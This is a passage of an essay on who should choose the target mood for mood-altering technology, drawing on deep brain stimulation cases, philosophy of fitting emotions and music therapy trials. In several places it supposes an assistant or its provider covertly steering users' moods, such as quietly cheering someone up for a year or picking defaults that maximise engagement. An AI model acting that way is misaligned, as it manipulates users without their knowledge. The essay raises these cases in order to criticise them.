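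In "The Moralistic Fallacy," D'Arms and Jacobson distinguish whether a feeling fits its object from whether it is useful. They imagine a rich and generous friend who is touchy about envy and will stop sharing if he suspects it. This gives his friends an excellent reason not to envy him, but his possessions are still enviable. Fit is also separate from moral propriety. A joke can be funny even if it is so cruel that laughing at it is wrong. The moralistic fallacy is to conclude that a feeling doesn't fit because it would be wrong to have it.

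The anger of Tamir's players was useful, but nothing in *Soldier of Fortune* made it fitting. The tenant's anger at her landlord is fitting even if she is too tired to use it. There can also be moral reasons against a feeling that someone both wants and finds useful. In *Valuing High Arousal Negative States Increases Negative Responses Toward Outgroups Across Cultures*, Clobert, Sasaki and colleagues found that people who valued states such as anger and fear were more likely to harm members of other cultural groups, even after accounting for how often they felt those states. A request for angry music before a protest might deserve more thought than the same request before a computer game.

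Suppose a woman whose husband died last month tells an assistant that she can't sleep. The assistant has good reason to help her calm down, and it could suggest a breathing exercise, which would leave her view of the loss alone. If it instead persuaded her that the loss is smaller than it feels, it would be treating her feeling as mistaken, and the fact that a feeling keeps her awake doesn't show that it is mistaken.

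Fit also doesn't require her to be miserable. If she enjoys a comedy the week after the funeral, nobody should play her sad music to correct her mood. Fit doesn't set a schedule for recovery, either. Berislav Marušić, in *Do Reasons Expire?* (2018), points out that a death is still a loss years later, yet grief usually fades and most people think this is all right. If the reason for grief remains, it is hard to explain why less grief should now be fitting. Philosophers disagree about the explanation, so a designer can't use fit to decide when an app should start cheering up the bereaved.

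Ordinary ideas of happiness may already include something like fit. *The good in happiness* presents evidence that people's judgments about who is happy depend partly on their judgments about value, and proposes that happiness, as people ordinarily understand it, is feeling good when one ought to. That "ought" may be broader than fit, because it could include the moral considerations that D'Arms and Jacobson keep separate. Still, if the proposal is right, making someone cheerful at the wrong time might not make them happy in the ordinary sense.

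### Whether a mood can fit

This is harder to apply to moods, because whether a feeling is fitting depends on its object, and a mood may not have one. If someone wakes up irritated at nothing, there seems to be nothing for the irritation to be right or wrong about. On this view, a mood can be pleasant, useful or harmful, but not fitting.

Jesse Prinz argues in *Gut Reactions* (2004) that moods do have an object, in that they represent how a person's life is going overall. A low mood would then fit a year of illness and unemployment, but would be mistaken in someone whose life was going well. This view explains how a person can be gloomy for good reason. It works less well for the mood that follows a bad night's sleep, which hardly seems to represent how someone's whole life is going.

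For practical purposes, it may be enough to ask what caused the mood. A subdued mood on the evening after a funeral continues the grief, and if the grief is fitting, there is some reason to leave the mood alone. Fittingness gives no such reason to keep a low mood caused by poor sleep if the person wants to be rid of it. This test doesn't require settling whether moods themselves are about anything, but it does require knowing the cause, which people often can't identify. A headband that measures valence can't identify it either, since it could read −0.3 after the funeral or after the bad night.

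## Who may choose the target: the user, a clinician or the provider

In 2012, the neurologist Matthis Synofzik and two colleagues described a patient who disagreed with his doctor about how happy he should be. The patient was a 33-year-old German man with severe obsessive-compulsive disorder and anxiety. Some years earlier, doctors had treated him with deep brain stimulation, implanting electrodes to send current into his nucleus accumbens, part of the brain's reward system. According to Nautilus' *Can You Overdose on Happiness?*, when the patient came in for a new battery, Synofzik tried settings from 1 to 5 volts and had him rate his happiness and anxiety from 1 to 10.

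| Setting | Happiness | Anxiety |
|---|---|---|
| 1 volt | about 2 | 8 |
| 2 volts | 3 | 6 |
| 3 volts | near normal | near normal |
| 4 volts | 10 | none |
| 5 volts | "a bit too much" | 7 |

The two men agreed on 3 volts, which would also spare the $5,000 battery. The next day, before going home, the patient asked for more because he wanted to be a "little happier" in the weeks ahead. Synofzik refused, saying that constant rapture might not be healthy and that people should leave room for their moods to rise and fall. The patient gave in but soon stopped coming to his checkups.

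This patient had tried the settings, rated them and said which direction he preferred, so nobody had to infer his mood or guess what he wanted. The only open question was who would make the final decision.

### The pacemaker comparison

Synofzik and his colleagues defended the refusal by pointing out that patients don't decide how to calibrate a heart pacemaker. Lone Frank, who wrote the Nautilus piece, replies that few people understand heartbeats but everyone is an expert on their own disposition. For *Researcher Perspectives on Ethical Considerations in Adaptive Deep Brain Stimulation Trials*, Muñoz, Kostick and colleagues (2020) interviewed 23 researchers working on brain stimulators that adjust themselves. One of them also thought the heart was different, because a pacemaker lets someone move about more but hardly affects who they are, whereas stimulating the reward system produces responses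 that belong to their personality. Another said that normal for a tremor patient means having no tremor, but wondered what normal was for mood or anxiety.

The pacemaker comparison supports letting a clinician set limits better than it supports letting one choose the target. A cardiologist can check whether a pacemaker keeps the heart beating properly without asking the patient's opinion. All the evidence about happiness in the table came from the patient. But he had felt 4 volts only briefly and couldn't know what two months of it would do to his sleep, judgment or savings. A neurologist who has seen patients become manic knows more about those risks.

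Synofzik and his colleagues objected to raising someone's happiness with a stimulator because it was expensive and nobody had good evidence of a benefit, not because they thought it wrong in principle. Those are fair reasons not to leave a patient at 4 volts, but this patient had asked to be only a little happier. A small increase with a checkup a week later would have partly met his request and given the doctors some of the evidence they lacked.

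### Happy but not cured

In *Health, Happiness and Human Enhancement*, Schermer (2011) discusses a young woman whose stimulator made her very happy but did not reduce her compulsions. She asked her psychiatrist, Damiaan Denys, to leave the settings alone because she finally felt well. He answered that his job was to rid her of her complaints, not to make her happy, and turned the device off.

Schermer thinks Denys was probably justified, because surgeons' time is scarce and doctors have no special training in how people should live. She doesn't think the goals of medicine settle the matter, since doctors already care about quality of life and some definitions of health include happiness. She also doubts the woman was better off. Following the philosopher L. W. Sumner, she takes wellbeing to be a person's satisfaction with their life, provided they know the facts about it and judge it by their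 own values. A patient who knew the current was causing her good mood, and that her compulsions were as disabling as ever, would probably conclude that little had improved. But if the patient knew this and still judged her life better with the device on, Schermer accepts that it would be better.

That "probably" is a prediction about patients, and later interviews count against it. For *Effects of Deep Brain Stimulation on the Lived Experience of Obsessive-Compulsive Disorder* (2015), De Haan, Rietveld and colleagues, including Denys, interviewed 18 people who had stimulators for OCD. Some participants' symptom scores had hardly changed, yet they said their lives had become much more livable, in some cases enough to make the difference between being suicidal or not. One participant, still preoccupied with compulsions, whistled along to the car radio on the way home from having the device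 turned on. All 18 preferred to have the stimulator, though they were not a random sample, and people who had given up on the treatment might have answered differently. Still, a doctor who counts only symptoms could turn off the part of the treatment that a patient values most.

### The user at the time

The user has the strongest claim to choose the target, because the user has to live with the result and knows what the mood is for. A mood's value depends on that purpose, and anyone else has to guess at it. A tenant preparing to call her landlord knows that she needs her anger, and a widower at home after the funeral knows why he is subdued.

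A mood can change the person who is choosing it. *Compulsive thalamic self-stimulation* (Portenoy, 1986) describes a 48-year-old woman with an electrode in her thalamus, a relay station deep in the brain. Doctors had implanted it for chronic pain and given her a control to adjust the current, and she discovered that it also produced erotic sensations. Mind Hacks' *Erotic self-stimulation and brain implants* (2008) quotes the details. At the worst times she stimulated herself all day, neglected her family and her hygiene, and developed an ulcer on the finger she used to turn the dial. She tampered with the device to get more current. She begged for someone to limit her access, but soon demanded the control back.

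Milder cases raise the same doubt. Seven of the participants de Haan and colleagues interviewed had phases of unusually high energy and spirits, lasting about two days, after a change of settings. Most of them wished the phase had lasted longer, though two found it a bit too much. *Elevated Mood Induced by Subthalamic Nucleus Deep Brain Stimulation* describes a calm patient who became ecstatic as soon as the examiners switched on one more electrode contact. He paced the room, grabbed an examiner by the leg and swung his arms as though conducting an orchestra. He rated his excitement at only 5 out of 10, up from 3 or 4, which suggests that someone in that state is a poor judge of whether to stay in it.

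Philosophers have a standard way of handling such cases. In *Harm to Self* (1986), Joel Feinberg distinguished soft paternalism, which interferes with a choice that isn't really voluntary, from hard paternalism, which overrides a voluntary choice for the person's own good. John Stuart Mill's example of the first is a man about to step onto an unsafe bridge. A passerby may pull him back, because he doesn't want to fall into the river. If he knows about the danger and wants to cross anyway, stopping him is hard paternalism. (Economists often use "soft" differently, for paternalism that works by gentle means.)

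Limiting the woman's access to her control would have been soft paternalism, at least while the compulsion lasted. The German patient is harder to classify. At 3 volts his mood was near normal, and nothing in the account suggests that he was confused, so overriding him for his own good looks like hard paternalism. Schermer would answer that respect for autonomy lets patients refuse treatment but doesn't entitle them to any treatment they ask for. A doctor can therefore decline to help without claiming authority over the patient's mood.

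That defense is less useful to a music app. An app with no sad songs is declining to help, but one that has them and plays something cheerful instead is interfering with what the listener is doing. If the listener is sober, informed and merely gloomy, that interference is hard paternalism, even if little is at stake.

### Whether the new mood is the user's own

Some critics of mood-changing drugs object even when the user is calm and well informed. In "The Tyranny of Happiness" (1998), the philosopher Carl Elliott imagines an accountant in an Illinois suburb who looks at his house and his lawn mower and wonders whether this is all there is. A psychiatrist could prescribe the antidepressant Prozac, which might make him feel better. But Elliott suspects that the man's alienation is a reasonable response to his life, and that treating it as a chemical problem would be a mistake.

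David DeGrazia defended such drugs in "Prozac, Enhancement, and Self-Creation" (2000). He describes a woman, Marina, who isn't ill but wants to be more outgoing and confident, and hopes that Prozac will help. Elliott might worry that she would lose touch with who she is. DeGrazia replies that people partly create themselves, and that a personality she chose based on her own values could be as authentic as the one she started with.

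Schermer applies a similar view to stimulators. She considers a change a person's own if they know how it came about and identify with it afterward. She notes that others require approval before the change, since a treatment that alters someone's outlook might also make them approve of it. She thinks approval afterward is enough, though she would find it reassuring if the patient approved both before and after, or with the device both on and off.

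De Haan and colleagues' interviews show why it is hard to choose the target for someone else. Five participants reported a stronger sex drive after stimulation in the same part of the brain. Three saw it as the return of something that OCD had suppressed, while the other two felt that it wasn't normal and didn't fit them.

DeGrazia seems right about who gets to decide, but the unease of Elliott's accountant may reflect something true about his life, whether or not a calmer version of him would be authentic. As with the widow's grief, the question is whether the feeling fits his circumstances, so an assistant could help him relax but shouldn't talk him out of his doubts. DeGrazia's view also requires people to know about the intervention. Marina knows she is taking Prozac, but someone whose assistant has been quietly cheering them up for a year can't decide whether to identify with the change,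 because they don't know that anyone made it.

### The user in advance

A person whose judgment might fail at a crucial moment can choose beforehand. In psychiatry, they can do this with a self-binding directive, also called a Ulysses contract after Ulysses (Odysseus), who had his crew tie him to the mast so that he could hear the Sirens without steering toward them. According to *Opportunities and risks of self-binding directives*, people use such a directive to consent in advance to compulsory treatment in a future crisis, and cannot revoke it during the crisis they wrote it for. Dutch law has provided for these directives since 2008, according to van Melle, van der Ham and colleagues (2023) in *Opportunities and challenges of self-binding directives*.

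Many of the people who would be bound by these directives like the idea. Gergel, Das and colleagues (2021), in *Reasons for endorsing or rejecting self-binding directives in bipolar disorder*, surveyed 932 people with bipolar disorder, a condition with episodes of mania and depression, and 77% thought a self-binding statement was a good idea. Among the 463 supporters who gave usable reasons, 89% said that illness distorted their thinking. Among the 65 opponents who gave usable reasons, 40% said that their thinking when unwell was valid. The level of support is uncertain because only about 6% of the charity mailing list completed the survey, and the question began by mentioning that some people thought the idea was good. But many respondents had direct experience of what they were describing, and 62% of those who gave reasons had been in hospital for their mental health.

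A user's earlier choice can also be wrong. Rainey and Erden (2020), in *Correcting the Brain?*, point out that a driver who regrets setting out can turn around, whereas a closed-loop implant might keep its user in a state chosen when someone first calibrated it. A music app could do something similar if a user asked it in January to keep her evenings cheerful and it was still trying to cheer her up on the night of her father's funeral in March. Richter (2026), in *The foundational role of autonomy for brain-computer interfaces*, suggests giving a mood implant an off switch for occasions such as funerals. Asking permission before each adjustment would keep the user in control but might interrupt her several times a day.

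Richter also discusses a 62-year-old Dutch man with Parkinson's disease. He was manic when his stimulator was on, and his doctors judged him unable to consent to treatment in that state. When it was off, he could consent but was severely disabled, and he chose to have it on. Richter thinks advance instructions could help in cases of untreatable mania. But if someone's personality merely changed, Richter would not remove the device against their present wishes, even if they had asked in advance for its removal.

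These cases suggest that binding makes sense when someone has a record of regret. A person who has had four manic episodes and regretted all of them has good evidence that they would regret a fifth. *Against Ulysses contracts for patients with borderline personality disorder* (Lundahl, Helgesson and Juth, 2020) opposes compulsory care based on such contracts when its benefits, or the patient's capacity to decide, are seriously in doubt. Most people setting up a mood app have no comparable record of regret, and an evening of badly chosen music does little harm.

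An assistant can take a user's earlier choice into account without enforcing it. Suppose a user says on Sunday that she always feels worse after playing breakup songs at one in the morning. If she asks for them on Wednesday night, the assistant can remind her of what she said and then play them if she still wants them.

### A clinician

A clinician knows the risks, has a professional duty to the patient, and sees the patient again. Patients often welcome clinician control. Muñoz and colleagues cite a 2016 study in which most people with conventional stimulators said they would rather have clinicians control the settings than do it themselves.

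The researchers whom Muñoz and colleagues interviewed were divided over how much control patients should have. Concerns about patients' autonomy and control came up with 57% of them, a figure that counts everyone who raised the subject, whatever their view. Some thought that patients must be able to override the device, and one imagined an implant that announced an adjustment so that the patient could refuse it. Others were wary of giving patients much control when the electrodes are in the reward system. One approved of letting patients turn the device on or off but not up. Some concerns were about clinicians, and one researcher wanted them to need the patient's permission for every change. Muñoz and colleagues did not interview patients for this study.

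Clinicians don't agree on a target, either. Helen Mayberg, who pioneered deep brain stimulation for depression, told Frank that she brings patients from minus 10 to 0 and that the rest is up to them. She sees depression as active pain and considers it naive to stimulate the reward system. Thomas Schläpfer, who does stimulate it, thinks the central symptom is an inability to feel pleasure. For Mayberg the treatment has worked once the pain lifts, while for Schläpfer the patient also has to start enjoying things. A patient's target mood could therefore depend on which of them provides the treatment.

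Clinicians still have a good claim to set limits. They can warn a patient that a setting tends to cause mania, or that wanting less and less sleep is a warning sign, and they can refuse dangerous settings. Within the safe range, they know little about whether a particular person should feel serene or excited. Denys could have told his patient that her compulsions might still improve at another setting and asked whether she wanted to keep looking. That would have used his expertise and left her to choose between relief and happiness.

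### The provider

The company that builds an assistant will influence the target whether or not it wants to, because it has to choose a default tone of voice and song order, and many users never change the settings. It can also compare results across millions of people, which no user or doctor can do.

Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein say in *Nudge* (2008) that nudges should make people better off "as judged by themselves". A nudge steers people without forbidding any option or making it much more expensive, as when a cafeteria puts the fruit at eye level. This standard seems to let a company set defaults without imposing its own idea of a good mood.

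Critics ask which of a person's judgments should count. In "Preference Purification and the Inner Rational Agent" (2016), Gerardo Infante, Guilhem Lecouteux and Robert Sugden argue that behavioral economists tend to imagine a perfectly rational person trapped inside the real one and try to satisfy that inner person's preferences. That inner person may not exist. Someone who eats cake and says she should eat less of it has two attitudes to cake, and psychology can't show that only one of them is her real preference.

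A nudge is supposed to leave users better off by their own judgment, but their mood affects that judgment. Sunstein (2018), replying to Sugden, conceded that this standard doesn't give a single answer when a nudge shapes what people later prefer, or when they would be content with several different outcomes. Suppose a company gives half its users a calm evening default and the other half a lively one, and three months later 80% of each group say they like what they have. Both defaults meet the standard, so the company can choose whichever sells more subscriptions.

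In *Wired Emotions*, Steinert and Friedrich (2019) examine devices that read brain signals and use them to influence feelings. They accept that such a device could do some good, for example by reminding patients to take their medicine when it detects that they are in a mood to do so. A company could use the same information to choose when to sell them something. Steinert and Friedrich mention a leaked Facebook document about detecting when teenagers needed a "confidence boost", which would interest advertisers. Facebook said at the time that it did not let advertisers target people by emotional state.

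Even if a provider has to pick some default, it doesn't have to pick a mood, so the complaint doesn't rule out every default. The provider can leave the user's mood alone unless asked, offer a choice of targets, and keep firm limits for emergencies, such as not helping a suicidal person feel more hopeless. It could also use Schermer's test and ask people about a default before they have used it and again after a few weeks without it.

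### Parents and employers

Parents often choose moods for their children, as when they read a bedtime story to calm them. A tired four-year-old can't weigh the benefits of calm, so few people would object if a parent asked an assistant for a quiet story instead of one about pirates. Steinert and Friedrich worry that people who outsource their feelings to a device may reflect on them less, though they don't present this as a finding. Similarly, a child whose tablet soothes every disappointment may get little practice at soothing herself. This concern is more about how often parents use such a tool than about whether they may choose the mood. Parents' authority should shrink as the child grows up. A 15-year-old who wants to listen to bleak music in her room has a better claim to choose her own mood than a toddler does.

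Employers have a weaker claim to choose the target, because they usually want to influence an employee's mood for their own benefit. Steinert and Friedrich report that companies already use identification badges that monitor employees' speech, to improve performance or obedience. An employee can refuse to let the company's assistant cheer him up, but refusing may have consequences for his job.

The best case for letting employers choose the target involves preventing harm to other people. Steinert and Friedrich discuss armies that might use a device to dampen soldiers' anger, which can lead to atrocities. This wouldn't be paternalism, since the aim would be to benefit civilians rather than the soldiers. But the same device could suppress fear, empathy or remorse, and an army might find those changes more useful. In ordinary jobs, an employer can get most of what it needs by setting rules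 for behavior. A call center can require its staff to be polite to an angry customer without making them feel serene.

### How an assistant differs from an implant

An assistant affects mood much less forcefully than an electrode does. No playlist will raise someone's mood from 3 to 10 in an afternoon, and a user who dislikes the result can close the app without needing surgery. The strongest reasons for overriding the user come from cases like the woman with the dial, so they apply to few of the requests an assistant receives. Steinert and Friedrich likewise consider indirect influence less troubling than direct stimulation. But weaker steering is also easier to miss, whereas the German patient had a device under his skin to remind him that something was acting on his mood.

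Steinert and Friedrich consider clinical and scientific settings the least troubling, because strict rules limit harm and require people to learn what a device does. Consumer products usually lack such procedures, so an assistant offered as a consumer product is more troubling than a clinical implant in this respect, though it acts on mood less forcibly. Clinical rules don't guarantee much thought about targets. *Ethical gaps in closed-loop neurotechnology* (Haag, Starke and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 66 clinical studies of closed-loop devices and found a dedicated ethical assessment in only one. Just 15 measured patients' quality of life after treatment.

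Most assistants have no clinician involved. Somebody at the hospital could at least notice when the German patient stopped coming to his checkups. If a user stops sleeping and spends every night talking excitedly to an assistant, its records may show the change, but no doctor is expecting to see him. The incentives also differ. Synofzik gained nothing by keeping his patient at 3 volts except longer battery life, whereas a company that earns more when people use its assistant for longer has a reason to prefer moods that keep them using it.

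A provider's default can also affect many people at once. If an assistant has 100 million users and its default mood makes things worse for one in a thousand, that is 100,000 people, most of whom will never complain because they don't know a default exists. In *Researchers’ Ethical Concerns About Using Adaptive Deep Brain Stimulation for Enhancement*, Kostick-Quenet, Kalwani and colleagues (2022) asked the same 23 stimulation researchers about mood enhancement. One wondered whether it would be better if everybody were a little happier, and saw that this would mean changing society as well as patients. All 23 thought that implants should not be used this way until scientists understood the brain targets better. The need for surgery will keep the number of such patients small for some time, but a software company can change the default for all its users in one update.

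## What music therapy shows about changing moods on purpose

A music therapist can agree on a goal with one client before choosing any music, whereas a software company picks a default mood for millions of strangers. *Music therapy for patients with depression* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) cites the American Music Therapy Association's definition of music therapy, in which a credentialed professional uses music to accomplish individualized goals within a therapeutic relationship. A playlist of calm piano pieces isn't designed around an individual's goals, and whoever compiled it has never met the listener.

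In active music therapy, the client sings, improvises or writes songs. In receptive music therapy, the client listens and then talks with the therapist about the feelings or memories that came up. Researchers call it music medicine when a patient only listens to recordings, as people do with an app. Lee and colleagues count music medicine as a type of music therapy, while Lassner, Siafis and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence for music therapy and music medicine in psychiatry*, treat it as separate.

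### Setting a goal with a client

*Music Therapy for Patients Who Have Undergone Hematopoietic Stem Cell Transplant* (Ratcliff, Prinsloo and colleagues, 2014) describes how a therapist and a client can plan a change of mood. The patients were recovering from transplants of blood-forming cells, mostly for leukemia, and met a music therapist for four 50-minute sessions. In the first session, patient and therapist picked 15 tracks that led from tense to relaxed, and in the second, 15 that led from sad to energized. The therapist turned each set into a 30-minute CD, and in the third session the patient reviewed both and made any changes. In the fourth, the patient chose one CD and listened to all of it. Patients then used the CDs on their own whenever they wanted to change their mood.

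Even here, the patients set only part of the target. The researchers had fixed the two routes in advance, and there was no CD for someone who wanted a good cry. But the patients helped decide which tracks counted as relaxing, and they chose which CD to play and when. They could also change their minds in front of someone who could ask why, a conversation that doesn't happen when an app infers a wish for calm from skipped tracks.

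Therapists may not always plan their use of music carefully. *Assessment of Music Experiences in Navigating Depression (AMEND)* calls for clearer definitions, structured assessments and more deliberate planning before music becomes part of a patient's care.

### Matching the mood first

Both of these CDs followed the iso principle, named after the Greek word for "equal". The psychiatrist Ira Altshuler proposed it in the 1940s to help psychiatric patients out of depressed or anxious moods. The therapist starts with music that matches the patient's present mood and then moves gradually toward the mood the patient wants. For someone who feels low, the session might open with slow, sad pieces and end with quick, cheerful ones.

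Starcke, Mayr and von Georgi (2021), in *Emotion Modulation through Music after Sadness Induction*, report that therapists in the 1950s mainly matched the music's tempo to the patient, and that from the 1970s on they put more emphasis on matching its emotion. The usual explanation is that matching music starts from how the person already feels, much as a friend might listen to a complaint before suggesting a walk. Starcke and colleagues add that no empirically based theory explains why the mood should then shift. If matching does help, a depressed person who puts on a sad song, perhaps for its calm, may also be taking a sensible first step toward feeling better.

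Engineers can write the principle as a schedule. *Applying Meta-Learning and Iso Principle for Development of EEG-Based Emotion Induction System* describes software that reads a listener's mood from scalp electrodes and adjusts its generated music every four bars, in five stages. At stage k it aims for

aim = start + (k − 1)/4 × (target − start)

For a listener who starts at a valence of −0.4 with a target of 0.4, the successive aims are −0.4, −0.2, 0, 0.2 and 0.4. If the listener should have reached −0.2 but still measures −0.4, the system adds half of the shortfall to the next aim and plays music for 0.1 instead of 0.

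So when a listener falls behind, this system plays music that is further from their mood, although the iso principle is meant to keep the two close. MindMelody's update rule measures each step from the latest estimate of the listener's mood, so its music would not get further ahead. The pace is also a guess. Twenty bars last about a minute at a moderate tempo, while the transplant patients' CDs spread the same kind of change over half an hour. Ratcliff and colleagues note that little research exists on how gradual the change should be.

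### Whether the order matters

Starcke and colleagues tested the principle online with 107 healthy adults. Participants first watched a scene of about three minutes from the film *The Champ*, in which a boxer dies after a fight and his young son tries to wake him. They then heard two classical pieces, each about 90 seconds long, in one of four orders: sad then happy, happy then sad, two sad or two happy. The sad pieces were by Bruch and Sinding, and the happy ones were Strauss's *Blue Danube* and a movement of Mozart's *A Little Night Music*. Before the film, after it and after each piece, participants rated how pleasant they felt on a nine-point scale and how strongly they felt ten positive and ten negative states.

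The film made people sad, and those who then heard sad music followed by happy music ended up in the best mood on every measure. On a scale from 10 to 50, their positive feelings averaged 5.5 points higher than those of people who heard two sad pieces, and 6.0 points higher than those of people who heard the happy piece first. But both of those groups had just heard sad music, so they might well have felt worse even if the iso principle were false. A proper test compares the sad-then-happy group with the people who heard two happy pieces, and the difference between them was too small to distinguish from chance.

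Women who heard sad music and then happy music scored 4.9 points higher on positive feelings than women who heard two happy pieces, but the difference was not statistically significant. Men showed no sign of the effect, but only 38 men were spread across the four groups. Starcke and colleagues also chose their sample size to detect a large effect, so they could easily have missed a small one. No group sat in silence, so some of the recovery may have been the sadness wearing off. No participant had depression or chose their own music, and the experiment ended too soon to show how long the improvement lasted.

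Ratcliff and colleagues' trial was closer to ordinary practice. They randomly assigned 90 patients to three groups. The first made the CDs described above, the second worked with a different therapist to make relaxing and energizing CDs in whatever order they liked, and the third had usual care. Patients in both music groups felt better after listening. On three of the four ratings they made at home, the improvement was slightly larger in the second group, which hadn't used the iso principle. A month later, neither music group reported a better quality of life than the usual-care group. However, the music groups had played their CDs only about ten times on average, and a quarter of all the patients had dropped out.

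Ratcliff and colleagues suggest that sorting tracks by tempo may have made the music reflect the patients' own preferences less. They also wonder whether people without a mood disorder get more from music that is relaxing throughout. Neither trial showed that matching the music to a person's current mood first works better than going straight to the mood they want, so an assistant that plays a cheerful song as soon as a sad user asks for one isn't contradicting established science.

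### How much music therapy helps with depression

The best-known summary is *Music therapy for depression*, a 2017 review by Aalbers and colleagues for Cochrane, an organization that reviews medical evidence. It covered nine studies with 421 people. Lassner and colleagues recalculated the review's comparison of usual care plus music therapy with usual care alone, and found an effect on depressive symptoms of 0.97 standard deviations, based on 274 patients.

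The standard deviation measures how widely patients' scores vary. If the scores follow a bell curve, an effect of 0.97 standard deviations means that the average patient who had music therapy ended up less depressed than about 83% of those who didn't. That would be a large benefit, but the estimate is imprecise. Its 95% confidence interval runs from 0.37 to 1.57, so the 83% could be anywhere from 64% to 94%.

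Lassner and colleagues rate the certainty of this result as very low, whereas Cochrane rated its own similar results as moderate. The trials were small, and small trials tend to exaggerate effects. Estimated effects of psychotherapy and psychiatric drugs have fallen from about 0.5 to 0.35 over a decade, probably because trials have become larger and better. Lassner and colleagues therefore advise treating their figures as upper limits. They found no clear advantage for music therapy over other psychological treatments. The benefit may also fade. When they combined several diagnoses, the effect on depressive symptoms was 0.57 at the end of treatment and 0.08, indistinguishable from zero, at follow-up.

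Lee and colleagues pooled trials published from 2014 to 2023 and also found an effect of 0.97. The effect was 1.55 when the comparison patients rested or waited, and 0.68 when they had some other treatment. Attention and having something to do may account for much of the benefit, though the two figures come from different trials and the patients may have differed too. Lee and colleagues rate the certainty of the evidence as very low and recommend music therapy only weakly.

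They found no advantage for certified music therapists, either. The effect was 0.97 with a certified therapist and 0.99 without one. Therapists may still add something, because some of the trials with certified therapists involved elderly people with dementia or in nursing homes, who may be harder to help. But without a proven advantage in reducing symptoms, the case for setting goals with the client rests mainly on the client's claim to decide.

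Cochrane has not replaced its 2017 review of depression, but it updated its review of music-based therapy for dementia in 2025. According to HealthDay's *Music-Based Interventions May Help Short-Term Depression, Behavior With Dementia* (2025), the therapy may improve depressive symptoms in the short term, but there is no evidence of long-term effects. Cochrane included only programs of at least five sessions, so the finding applies to courses of therapy rather than occasional songs.

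### Why blinding is hard

Hiding the treatment from patients is harder in a music trial than in a drug trial because they can hear the music. Lee and colleagues judged 25 of the 26 trials they reviewed to be at high risk of bias because patients or staff knew who was getting which treatment. The remaining trial gave its comparison group headphones that muffled noise. *Autonomic nervous system markers of music-elicited analgesia in people with fibromyalgia* describes a trial that at least kept the researcher from knowing what each participant heard. Participants listened to a numbered track of music, nature sounds or silence, and were told to keep their headphones on even if they heard nothing.

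Lassner and colleagues point out that there is no placebo music therapy, so patients know whether they are getting it. This matters a great deal because patients often rate their own mood. Someone who hoped for music but was put on a waiting list may rate their week lower out of disappointment, while someone who likes the therapist may rate it higher out of politeness.

Researchers can more easily hide which treatment they expect to work when everyone gets music. Starcke's participants could tell they were listening to Strauss, but had little reason to guess which order should work best. In the transplant trial, the therapist explained the iso principle to the patients who used it, which should have raised their expectations, but they still did no better than the others.

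Systems that adapt music to the listener offer a similar opportunity, because researchers can play some people music that follows an unrelated signal. *Artificial intelligence-generated and algorithmically personalized music interventions* (Jin, 2026) reviewed 21 studies of music that an algorithm had selected, altered or composed. Eight included a comparison that could separate the algorithm's effect from the effect of hearing music, and all eight favored the algorithm. This is encouraging, but none of the 21 studies blinded participants or measured their expectations, and the median sample was 22. Nobody had independently replicated any specific finding. Jin concludes that the evidence justifies more research but not clinical use.

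### Apps that aim for a mood

Mallik and Russo (2022), in *The effects of music & auditory beat stimulation on anxiety*, tested software from the company LUCID on 163 people who were taking medication for anxiety. The user enters their current mood as a point on the plane of valence and arousal. The software then uses data on other listeners' responses to predict which sequence of tracks will lead from that mood to calm, the target its designers chose.

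It is fairly harmless for the designers to set the target here, because the participants had agreed to join a trial of an anxiety treatment. People who open an app that advertises calm are nearly asking for calm, unlike people who open a general assistant to sort out a tax return.

Participants listened at home for 24 minutes with their eyes closed. They heard music, music with auditory beats (a pulsing tone that some researchers think encourages relaxed brain rhythms), the beats alone, or pink noise, a steady hiss. The figures below are the average drops in participants' scores on an anxiety questionnaire.

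| Participants and symptom | Music with beats | Music | Beats | Pink noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moderately anxious, bodily symptoms | 4.4 | 3.4 | 1.9 | 2.1 |
| Moderately anxious, anxious thoughts | 6.4 | 3.4 | 3.1 | 4.4 |
| Highly anxious, bodily symptoms | 7.0 | 8.8 | 4.7 | 6.6 |
| Highly anxious, anxious thoughts | 8.7 | 10.1 | 5.7 | 8.7 |

Every group became calmer, including the one that listened to 24 minutes of pink noise. Among moderately anxious people, music with beats reduced both kinds of symptom more than pink noise did, while music alone did so only for bodily symptoms. Among highly anxious people, no treatment clearly outperformed pink noise. Each figure is based on only 15 to 27 people, and everyone could hear which treatment they had.

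The trial also couldn't show whether entering a starting mood helps. No group heard the same tracks in a fixed or random order, so any benefit could have come from pleasant slow music in general.

*A scoping review of music-based digital therapeutics for stress, anxiety, and depression* (Venkatesan, Demetriou and colleagues, 2026) examined 22 commercial apps. One app, Spiritune, asks users for their current mood and the mood they want, so users state the target themselves. In a study of 196 adults, ten minutes of Spiritune's music for work improved mood more than pop hits, a popular focus playlist or office noise. But the researchers assigned the music, so the study tested Spiritune's compositions and not the value of asking people what they want. Only four of the 22 apps had published experiments that isolated the effect of music on stress, anxiety or mood. Venkatesan and colleagues consider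 the evidence too limited to say whether such apps work in everyday life.

Another of the four, Music Care, follows a fixed sequence. *A web app-based music intervention reduces experimental thermal pain* describes its 20-minute "U" sequence, which starts at 80 to 95 beats per minute, slows to as little as 40 and speeds up again at the end. All but the last section is in a minor key, to acknowledge the patient's suffering. The designers compare this to the iso principle, but a fixed opening can match the listener's mood only by chance. As with music therapy, the app's results seem to depend on what it is compared with. Its music left patients less anxious than silence did in a trial of 309 people having medical procedures, but no less anxious than an audiobook did in a trial of 24.

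MeloTune, the iPhone app that predicts where a listener's mood is heading, lets listeners choose whether to state their mood. Xu also had to prevent a feedback loop in shared listening. One person's phone can change a companion's playlist, which changes the companion's behavior, and the companion's phone may then broadcast a new mood that starts another round. The app breaks this loop by temporarily leaving such changes out of the mood it broadcasts.

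### A language model that plans the path

MindMelody, the system that reads mood from scalp electrodes, gives the planning to a language model. Zhang and colleagues describe these steps:

1. A decoder turns the electrical recording into an estimate of valence and arousal, plus a short record of how both are changing.
2. The software puts the estimate into words and retrieves related passages from a database of about 1,000 entries, drawn from music-therapy guidelines and research on music and emotion.
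3. The language model Qwen2.5-7B uses these passages to write a plan. It covers the tempo, the texture, the loudness of each section and the path that the listener's mood should follow.
4. A music generator produces ten seconds of music from the plan and the brain data.
5. The system takes a new reading and plans again.

The language model chooses the path, whereas the transplant patients and their therapist chose it together. Zhang and colleagues describe no step in which the listener sets the target. They mention collecting listeners' feedback, but their update formula doesn't include it.

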